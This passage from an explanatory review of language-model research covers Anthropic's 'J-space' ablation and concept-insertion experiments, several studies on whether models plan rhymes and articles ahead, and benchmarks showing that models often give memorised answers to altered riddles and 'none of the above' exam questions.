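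This distinction may also explain why Claude said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, although it had used two paths to compute the sum. If those paths run outside J-space, Claude can't easily report them.

### Removing J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time, so to find out which abilities depend on J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the 10 most active J-space directions at every token position. They kept any direction whose word was among Claude's 10 most likely next tokens, because removing it might only have stopped Claude from saying an answer it had already found. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

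Heavy ablation cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but did much less damage to the prediction of ordinary text. Where it changed a prediction, Claude remained fluent but missed something it would have had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name.

The team then tried 14 tasks on Sonnet 4.5 and compared the results with those of an intact Haiku 4.5:

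| Effect of heavy ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Scores fell well below those of Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, translation, sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same grade-school maths problems. The ablation harmed Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think that the written steps do work that J-space would otherwise do. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can carry part of a computation.

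The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation for the results on the other 12 tasks. In all the tasks the model could still do, it could choose from a short list or copy words from the prompt, while in those it failed, it had to come up with the words itself. The lens finds directions that make the model say particular words, so removing them might harm open-ended writing whether or not the task requires reasoning. Sparing the 10 most likely next tokens protects the word that Claude is about to write, but not words it will need later.

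The trivia questions make this explanation more plausible. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need J-space, and the model could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. But trivia questions, which also ask for facts, were among the tasks the model failed. One difference is that it had to produce the answer instead of picking it from a list. Comparing the same questions with and without options would show how much of the damage is due to the form of the answer.

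A smaller experiment avoids some of this difficulty. Each of its 63 prompts implied something without naming it, as croissants and the Louvre imply France. Claude had to name either that country or a different one, so both tasks required a one-word answer that wasn't in the prompt. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers barely affected Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude wrongly answer "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Claude apparently needed the concept in those layers to avoid the obvious answer.

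### A separate format in shared machinery

Anthropic published the research with an *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), who helped develop the modern form of global workspace theory. They call the result a landmark in consciousness research but point out an important difference from the brain. Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own neurons, with long connections to distant regions, whereas J-space is spread over ordinary units that also carry other information.

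The separation in Claude is therefore mainly one of format, with information in J-space stored in a form that many parts of the network can read. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-space directions up to about 10 times as much as random ones. Some attention heads also seem to specialise in copying J-space activity from one token position to another.

To test these heads, the researchers inserted a concept, such as lightning, into Claude's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude normally named the concept in 54 per cent of trials, but in only 9 per cent after the researchers removed the most specialised 1 per cent of heads in the J-space layers. Removing those heads changed Claude's next-token prediction at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. A small set of heads can therefore be very important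 for reporting a concept but have little effect on continuing text, even though the two processes share most of the network.

Dehaene and Naccache initially questioned whether J-space had a small enough capacity to count as a workspace, because it had about 25 active directions and people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. The Anthropic team responded by giving Claude lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read were present at once across all the J-space layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared after Claude had read just a few. J-space seems to have represented the category rather than 80 separate items.

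The limit can affect a calculation. When Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the answer appeared near the top of the lens's readout in 95 per cent of trials. When it also had to think about citrus fruits, this fell to 72 per cent. Holding several unrelated things in mind may therefore put pressure on the model. However, the experiment measured only what appeared in J-space, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have given the right answer.

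The commentators also asked whether information enters J-space all at once, as it seems to enter awareness in the brain. In an experiment added after their first draft, the team mixed the input vectors for two countries. Early layers reflected the mixture, but from just over a third of the way through the model, the activity usually settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests a system with limited capacity, but say its limits may differ from those of people.

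Anthropic's own staff ran all the main experiments on Claude, whose weights are not public, so independent checks are especially valuable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another invited commentator, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic has also released its code and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can test the parts most relevant to this dispute, particularly the tasks that seem to bypass J-space.

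### Limits of the lens

The lens has directions only for single-token concepts, so it shows the fragment "phot" instead of "photosynthesis". An extended version of the method, which builds directions for longer words, let the researchers swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of their names did not work. Some of the failures in the earlier experiments may therefore be due to the lens.

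The readout is also a list of words that doesn't show how they relate to one another. McCoy and colleagues found that models tie words to roles, so J-space may have an organisation that the lens misses. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and they don't know what causes information to enter J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict whether a new task will need J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it, but this would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass J-space true by definition. It would also leave a gap in safety audits that use the lens, since they might miss harmful behaviour that training had made automatic.

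A better definition would depend on something researchers can measure separately, such as how much practice the model has had. If practice makes a task automatic, removing J-space should impair common tasks less than rare ones of equal difficulty. Caesar ciphers would be a good test because removing J-space damaged Claude's decoding of them, and McCoy and colleagues have already measured which shifts are common in web text. If Claude could still decode a shift of 13 without J-space but not a shift of 12, it would be relying on practice for the familiar cipher and on J-space for the unfamiliar one.

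## Whether models plan ahead when they write

The hidden steps that researchers found in Claude, such as "spider" on the way to 8, came just before the answer. Writing often takes more foresight. A poet who starts a line without knowing how it will end may find that no last word both rhymes and makes sense. A language model has the same problem, because it writes one token at a time and can't change earlier ones.

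A model writing a rhyming line could choose each word to suit the text so far and look for a rhyme only when it needs one, as the pattern-matching view would lead us to expect. Or it could choose the last word early and write towards it. This is closer to structured reasoning, because the chosen word is an intermediate result that affects the words before it. The finished line may look the same either way, so researchers have changed models' internal activity to see which words change.

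### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans without writing the plan down. The first, forward planning, requires that an internal representation of a word or concept cause the model to produce it later than the next token. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also shape the words before the planned one so that it fits.

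Being able to predict a later word from a model's activity isn't enough to meet either condition. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict a number several tokens ahead, even though the model only has to keep adding 2.

The second condition is harder to meet than the first. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" has not shaped the word before it.

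A representation can also have a delayed effect without any sign of the model preparing for it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers inserted a representation of "lightning" into Claude's activity. This made Claude say the word, but only at the point in its reply where it named the thought.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The simplest case of backward planning requires a model to plan only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first. It can choose "an" over "a" based on the next word only if it already represents a word that begins with a vowel.

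They tested five models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", which is a good heuristic because "a" is much more common than "an" in English. Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the 14-billion-weight model exceeded 80 per cent.

Smaller models can make such errors even when they can work out the later word. In a similar task, a model read that there were five dogs and that four went away. It then had to continue "Now there" with "is 1", whereas a larger remainder would have required "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

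Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the preceding article. These features activated others that favoured "an". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, models became less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. When they multiplied the features' activity by five in cases the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. Where "a" was correct, switching off or amplifying the planned-word features made little difference, presumably because the models already wrote "a" by default.

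A less interesting explanation is that the "accountant" features might push directly towards the token "an". To check, the researchers changed those features while holding all the others fixed. The effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of the usual effect seems to pass through the features that choose the article. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is a less plausible explanation for "there is 1 dog".

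The middle-sized models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. When the models with 4 and 8 billion weights wrongly wrote "a", far fewer of the features for the planned word were active than when they chose correctly. Results were weaker on a Spanish version, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la". The features there responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

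### Claude's rabbit

Rhyme requires a model to look further ahead. In 2025, the Anthropic team that traced the Dallas question asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using an attribution graph, the team traced "rabbit" back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The line break is a token, so a model can store information there.

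Suppressing the "rabbit" features led Claude to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, from "like a starving", which sets up an animal, to "a powerful", which sets up a habit, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The team also tried suppressing the planned words and inserting "green" at each position in the prompt. This affected the rhyme only when they made the edit at the line break.

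In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made Claude end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning but weaker evidence of backward planning, because the figure counts only last words. The evidence that earlier words changed to suit the last word comes from a small number of examples. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or Claude may sometimes improvise.

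Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude itself, but four studies from 2026 have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### Looking for the same plan in open models

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model in their analysis produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but its features showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Later in the line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copied the sound it had to match, such as "-ayed", and used it to pick a word.

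To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and inserted features for a new one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. The researchers then compared two versions of the second line without its last word, one written normally and one written after the edit. If the edit had made the model prepare for the new rhyme, the version written after the edit should have led to that rhyme more often. With the edit still in place, the model ended both versions with the new rhyme about equally often, so there was little evidence of backward planning.

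The researchers did find signs of planning over a few words, though only in a small minority of couplets. In these, the largest model activated a feature for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before writing "in the night". When the researchers inserted such features while a model continued a children's story, the model sometimes wrote a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". The results depended on how strongly they inserted the features.

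Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used a simpler tool than a transcoder. To turn a rhyme for "sing" into a rhyme for "light", they averaged a model's activity over 85 first lines ending in each sound and took the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

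Each $\bar{x}$ is the average activity at one position in one layer. They added $s$ to the residual stream at a single token and let the model write the second line.

After this edit at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme changed too. Given a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the edit and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

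To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to a reader who doesn't know the line has to rhyme. All the models chose a word with the intended sound more often than chance. Lines written after the edit suggested the new sound nearly as strongly as ordinary lines suggested the original one.

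This is evidence that the rhyme influences the words before it, but some of the effect could come from the subject of the poem. If first lines ending in "-ight" are often about evenings, the averaged vector may encode that subject as well as the sound. A second line about evenings would then make "night" a likely ending even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues also ran a version of the article test, using questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Changing activity at the question mark to favour the other answer shifted the choice of article in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen found that small models always wrote "a" before "accountant", but the two results are compatible. The questions were different, and a model may respond to a strong intervention favouring a word without reliably choosing the right article by itself.

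### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

Changing the model's activations at the last word of the first line has a drawback as a test of planning. That word determines the rhyme, so if an edit makes the rest of the model process "wing" as "light", even a model that improvises will produce the new rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line and attends back to that word. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because the line-break token has no sound to rhyme with.

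Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the same position in 14 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They checked separately whether a probe could read the coming rhyme there and whether the model used that information.

In ordinary text, the probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, probes at the line break did much better. The line-break probes' advantage over probes at the first word of the second line generally grew with model size.

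Ma and Rui then patched activity from a poem with a different rhyme into the model and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. The table gives the results of patching every layer at one position in the largest model in each family and in a smaller Gemma model.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
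| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. In that model, patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the line break began to work. The rhyme information apparently moves from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads carry most of it. Patching only the information carried by those heads produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for patching all the activity at the line break in the best single layer.

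The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 lines for each, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large to be sampling error. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme. Their experiment shows that information at the line break causes a later word, which is forward planning, but it doesn't show whether that information shapes the words in between.

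### The smallest models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's line-break result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Inserting features for a new rhyme word had an effect only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the model wrote the rhyme. But the prompt already contained the rest of the line, so the model had little left to plan.

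In a fairer test, Jacopin stopped the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole line. Inserting "around" into Gemma 2 2B at that point made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. One of those lines, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended on the original rhyme. By the end of the line, the edit no longer affected the rhyme.

Counting every line that ended in the new rhyme would have hidden this. That count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which looks like a small success, but many of those lines repeated "around". When Jacopin excluded lines in which the inserted word came before the final word, the count fell from 20 without the edit to 4 with it.

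Jacopin had chosen the features in these tests because they promote particular words. Such features are good at making a model say a word immediately, but they might miss a plan stored in some other form. The last experiment therefore used no transcoder. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that differed only in the final word of the third line, which called for a different rhyme in the fourth. Jacopin then copied all the activity at the line break from one poem into the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could be due to chance.

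The model was not good at poetry, and matched the original rhyme in fewer than a third of its lines. Even so, the experiment was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4 per cent of lines, so it rules out a rate in this model anywhere near the 70 per cent found in Claude. The activity at the line break did differ between the two poems, so the model had stored something about the third line there, but it didn't use that difference to choose the rhyme. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" and doesn't claim to have refuted the result in Claude.

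### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. In Anthropic's example, the model chooses a specific word before the line begins, and that word affects the structure of the whole line. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning if a rhyme sound influences the words that lead up to it. A model could meet that standard by looking back at the first line halfway through the second and preparing a short phrase. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B did something like this. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the next word only near the end of the second line. Planning is common in small models by the looser standard, but rare even in large open models by the stricter one.

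The tests of backward planning also differ, which may explain why two of the studies disagree about it. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view when they asked the model to supply the last word. A model that can find a rhyme for almost any half-finished line will then succeed with either version, even if one was better prepared. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so the model had to infer the rhyme from the half-finished line alone. Their test is more sensitive to slight preparation, but a shared subject is also more likely to be mistaken for a plan.

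The choice of instrument can change a result greatly. In one of Jacopin's set-ups, replacing a single inserted feature with another increased the measured effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability, but that probability was so small that the word still had less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing. Jacopin also found that the length of averaged vectors varied from about 4 in one small Llama model to 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying them all by 1.5 doesn't produce an equally strong intervention in every model.

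Size explains some of the remaining difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably at least a hundred times larger than the models Jacopin tested, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size. But Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no effect at the line break, while Gemma-3-27B and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did show one. Something about how Google built or trained those two models must also matter. Gemma's use of separate tokens for the comma and the line break can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and showed no effect.

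The patching test on Gemma 2 2B left the last word of the third line unchanged, so the model could still look back at that word for the rhyme, as Maar and colleagues' results suggest small models do. A negative result at the line break is therefore compatible with a positive one at the last word.

Running the same test on all the models would settle more than another new method. Researchers could patch the first line's last word and the line break separately, using pairs of poems that differ in one word, and record both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They should also block the model from attending to the first line's last word once it has started the second line. The model should still rhyme if it stored a plan at the line break, but fail if it improvises. Patching needs no transcoder, so researchers could run this test on any open model that fits on their hardware. The results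 would also help answer Jacopin's remaining question of how small a model can be and still show everything that Anthropic found in Claude.

### From a rhyme to an argument

Even a clear result on rhyme would be weak evidence about whether a model plans an argument. A rhyme is unusually easy to plan because its position and sound are set in advance, and a single word satisfies the requirement. An argument may depend on several claims made in a certain order, and the writer may discover halfway through that one of them is false. Planning an argument could require comparing different routes to a conclusion, which none of the rhyme experiments tested.

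Planning mechanisms don't seem to carry over from one task to another. The attention heads that move rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for choosing articles and writing couplets. They suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning most improves their predictions. A model could therefore plan reliably when choosing "an" before "accountant" but not plan at all when writing a proof. We would expect this if familiarity determines where a model develops internal structure.

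Ordinary training may give models little reason to plan further ahead. When a model in training wrongly guesses "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" and the model continues from there, so it never has to finish a sentence it started badly. Reinforcement learning does make a model continue from its own mistakes, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could encourage planning. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on their planning measures than the original versions. This fits the suggestion, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the later training was responsible.

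A comparable experiment on an argument would change the conclusion a model represents before it starts writing, then check whether its opening premises change to support the new conclusion. Researchers would first have to find that representation, which is harder when no single word stands for the conclusion. Hanna and Ameisen propose looking for a pattern of activity that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing backwards from that pattern.

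## What altered versions of familiar problems show

A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, stayed one night and rode out on Sunday. How is this possible? The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. If he rode out on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is the day after Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 matched pairs like this one.

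On the altered version, a model that relies on resemblance to the original will still mention the horse, while one that works from the wording will answer that a night has passed. The two questions are nearly the same in topic, length and wording, so those factors can't explain much of any difference in scores.

The altered question is also easier, so difficulty can't explain a failure on it. Experiments on small models gave conflicting results on problems that are unfamiliar but easy, and the riddles test commercial models on problems of this kind.

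### Thirty riddles and their twins

Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, giving 5,400 responses in total. The models were told to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks closely matched a human marker's on a sample of 240. On average, the models got 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. A group of 100 people, who answered six questions each, got 50.5 per cent of the genuine riddles and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones right.

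The researchers also tested how well the models had memorised the genuine riddles. They gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows each model's accuracy and how many of the 30 riddles it completed almost exactly.

| | Riddles completed almost exactly | Accuracy on genuine riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
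| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Remembering a riddle helped models solve the original but made them less likely to solve an altered version. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high. From an even chance, that is a rise to about 59 per cent for the original and a fall to about 43 per cent for the altered version. The effect is modest, but it shows that the stored text influenced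 the answers.

The comparison with people is less fair on the genuine riddles, because the team excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while many of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. Neither people nor models could rely on having seen the altered riddles before. Most models did much worse than people on these, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better, so not all language models fail this way. The other eight models averaged about 46 per cent.

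Some of the altered riddles have more than one good answer. The marking sometimes allowed for this, and a model that said the horse's name was Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday got the point. In another altered riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish and have one each. The answer key accepts only four as the number of people, although a grandfather, father and son could also have one each, with one fish left over. About ten of the 30 questions would need to have this problem to explain the whole gap, and the answer key doesn't seem to contain that many.

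Asking "How is this possible?" also suggests that there is something to explain, much as mentioning a stove suggests that it will heat the stew. That may push a model towards a trick answer, but it would push people the same way, and they still answered most of the altered riddles literally.

The study's main limitation is that the models had to answer quickly. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode, and the one-sentence explanation left little room for working. But they switched thinking off only for Qwen3.5, because its long responses kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. Any of those that think by default had an advantage, so the default for Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular is worth checking. The study shows what models say when they answer at once. Given more time, they might notice their mistakes, as a person who blurts out "the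 horse" might.

### When the model writes out its working

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a different answer from the original, and asked 11 models to reason step by step. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the original solution. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among five small open models, the best gave 74 correct answers and the worst gave 33.

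*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to write long chains of thought. Its 164 questions included maths problems with an added condition and puzzles with a changed premise. One puzzle starts with a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected this as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went on to the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the well-known version. Another puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic problem about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

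In both cases, the model had read the change and then overruled it. To measure how often this happens, the team asked another language model whether the opening of each attempt reflected the altered condition, and calculated accuracy for only those attempts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_k c_k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ reached the right answer, and $p_k$ is 1 if its working reflected the condition. On altered problems from a mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49 per cent on this measure and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 59 per cent. Yet QwQ-32B's working reflected the altered condition slightly more often, in 82 per cent of attempts compared with 76 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't good evidence that thinking makes a model worse, but long working had no visible benefit on these problems.

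Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the model's working with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then fell steeply. In failed attempts, that share grew as the working went on. A model that is solving the wrong problem will write paragraphs that resemble that problem's solution, so the measure describes the error more than it explains it. The measure does show that a model can start an attempt correctly and drift towards the original solution partway through.

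The results of the two studies show that a long chain of thought can lead back to the familiar answer. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how often this happens with the reasoning models of 2026.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

An older kind of test changes a problem in ways that a good reasoner can handle or ignore. In GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in grade-school maths problems and added irrelevant details. A shopping problem might mention that some of the apples were green when only their number matters. According to *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), the irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than the new numbers did.

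Testers need both altered riddles and questions with irrelevant details to see whether a model changes its answer when it should and keeps it otherwise. A model that always gave the remembered answer would fail every altered riddle, but irrelevant details would never mislead it. A model that treated every detail as a clue might solve the altered riddles but be misled by irrelevant details. The 2024 scores are too old to show how often irrelevant details mislead current models.

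### Exams without the right answer

Multiple-choice exams make it possible to alter thousands of questions in the same way. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct one. A model has to reject every other option, because it can no longer pick the words that usually go with the question.

They tried this on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and on 950 university-entrance questions that had never been public. They didn't ask the models to show their working, although some of the 16 models do so anyway. These are some of the results for MMLU in English:

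| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as DeepSeek-R1-70B, scored higher than it on the original questions but only half as high on the altered ones. In a later version of the work, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) conclude that training for reasoning predicts robustness better than size does.

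GPT-3.5's 9 per cent is more surprising than a low score would be. To allow for guessing, the team used a measure called Cohen's kappa. With $M$ options and accuracy $a$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{a - 1/M}{1 - 1/M}$$

Random guessing scores 0. With four options, GPT-3.5's accuracy of 9% gives $(0.09 - 0.25)/0.75 \approx -0.21$. That is worse than chance, so GPT-3.5 must have avoided "None of the other answers". The researchers suggest it did so because exams often include this option but seldom make it the correct one. Avoiding it is a clear case of pattern matching. It also makes the test harder to interpret, because a low score may reflect a tendency to avoid one phrase more than an inability to reason about the subject.

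Memorised exam questions seem to explain only a small part of the drop, because it still averaged about 50 per cent on questions that had never been public, compared with 57 per cent on MMLU.

The altered questions may also be harder for any reasoner. Someone can answer the original by seeing that one option fits better than the rest, but to answer the altered version they have to be sure that each of the three remaining options is wrong. If they judge each of those options correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they will reject all three $0.9^3 \approx 73$ per cent of the time. Without results from people on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from this extra difficulty.

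Some of the altered questions may not have a clear answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same replacement in 100 medical exam questions, and a clinician confirmed "None of the other answers" as correct in only 68. Exams often ask for the best answer, so when that option is replaced, the next best may be defensible. A script prepared the MMLU questions and filtered out only those whose options had unsuitable wording, so many without a clear answer may remain.

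Accuracy still fell on the 68 questions that passed the check, even though every model was prompted to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93 to 84 per cent, o3-mini from 96 to 79 and Llama 3.3 70B from 81 to 43. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much. The sample is small, so DeepSeek-R1's drop of six questions could plausibly reflect a true drop of anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

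### The same test on newer models

Newer models do better but still show the weakness. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 on medical questions that always offered "None of the above". With thinking on, it got 94.6 per cent right when a substantive option was correct and 73.9 per cent when "None of the above" was correct. The two scores come from different questions, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty.

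Difficult cases bring the scores down further. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, removed the correct diagnosis from clinical cases published in a medical journal. GPT-5.2 then chose "None of the Above" about half the time, and GPT-4o 30 per cent of the time. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose that option in only 4 of the 18 cases where no listed diagnosis was right, and in none of the 52 cases where one was. We would expect this from a model that needs strong evidence to reject a whole list, although 18 cases are too few for a reliable rate.

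The wording of the option matters too. When Guo and colleagues replaced "None of the Above" with "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose that option in only 25 per cent of the cases, and "I need assistance" in 20 per cent. The three options don't mean quite the same thing, since confidently ruling out every listed diagnosis is different from not knowing, but choosing any of them would have avoided a wrong diagnosis.

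Correct choices can also be poor evidence of reasoning. *RealFin* (2026) applied the replacement to finance questions and checked the models' explanations as well as their answers. Several models, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose "none of the above" more than 85 per cent of the time on the English questions, but their explanations supported the choice only 8 to 30 per cent of the time. These models may fall back on that option when nothing looks familiar, which is the opposite of GPT-3.5's habit.

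### Three explanations

There are at least three ways to explain why a model gives the old answer to a new question. The memorised answer may take over before the model has used the changed detail. The model may have used the detail but assumed that it was a typing error, and helpfully answered the usual question. Or the model may be able to solve the altered problem but choose the wrong strategy, such as looking for a trick because the question sounds like a riddle. They lead to different predictions:

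| Explanation | If the model thinks before answering | If the prompt carries a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The memorised answer takes over | Errors fall if the working checks the answer against the question | A warning that the question has changed helps least with the best-known riddles |
| The model assumes a typing error | The working mentions the change and dismisses it | A warning that the wording is deliberate removes most errors |
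| The model chooses the wrong strategy | Errors fall once the model tries a literal reading | A hint that there may be no trick removes most errors |

The riddle study partly supports the memory explanation, since models did worse on the altered version of a riddle when they remembered the original well. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised equally many riddles, and one got 34.6 per cent of the altered versions right while the other got 86.0. Memorising a riddle therefore doesn't force a model to repeat its answer. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost exactly and still failed on about half the altered versions. It may have remembered answers without the wording, which the completion test wouldn't detect.

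Fascendini and colleagues favour the explanation that models use the wrong strategy. When models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8 per cent of the errors involved an inventive reading where a literal one was enough. But answering that the horse is called Sunday is both inventive and memorised, so this figure fits the memory explanation equally well. Counting how many wrong answers repeat the original riddle's solution would help to separate the two explanations. If most do, memory is the more likely cause, whereas new tricks would point to the wrong strategy.

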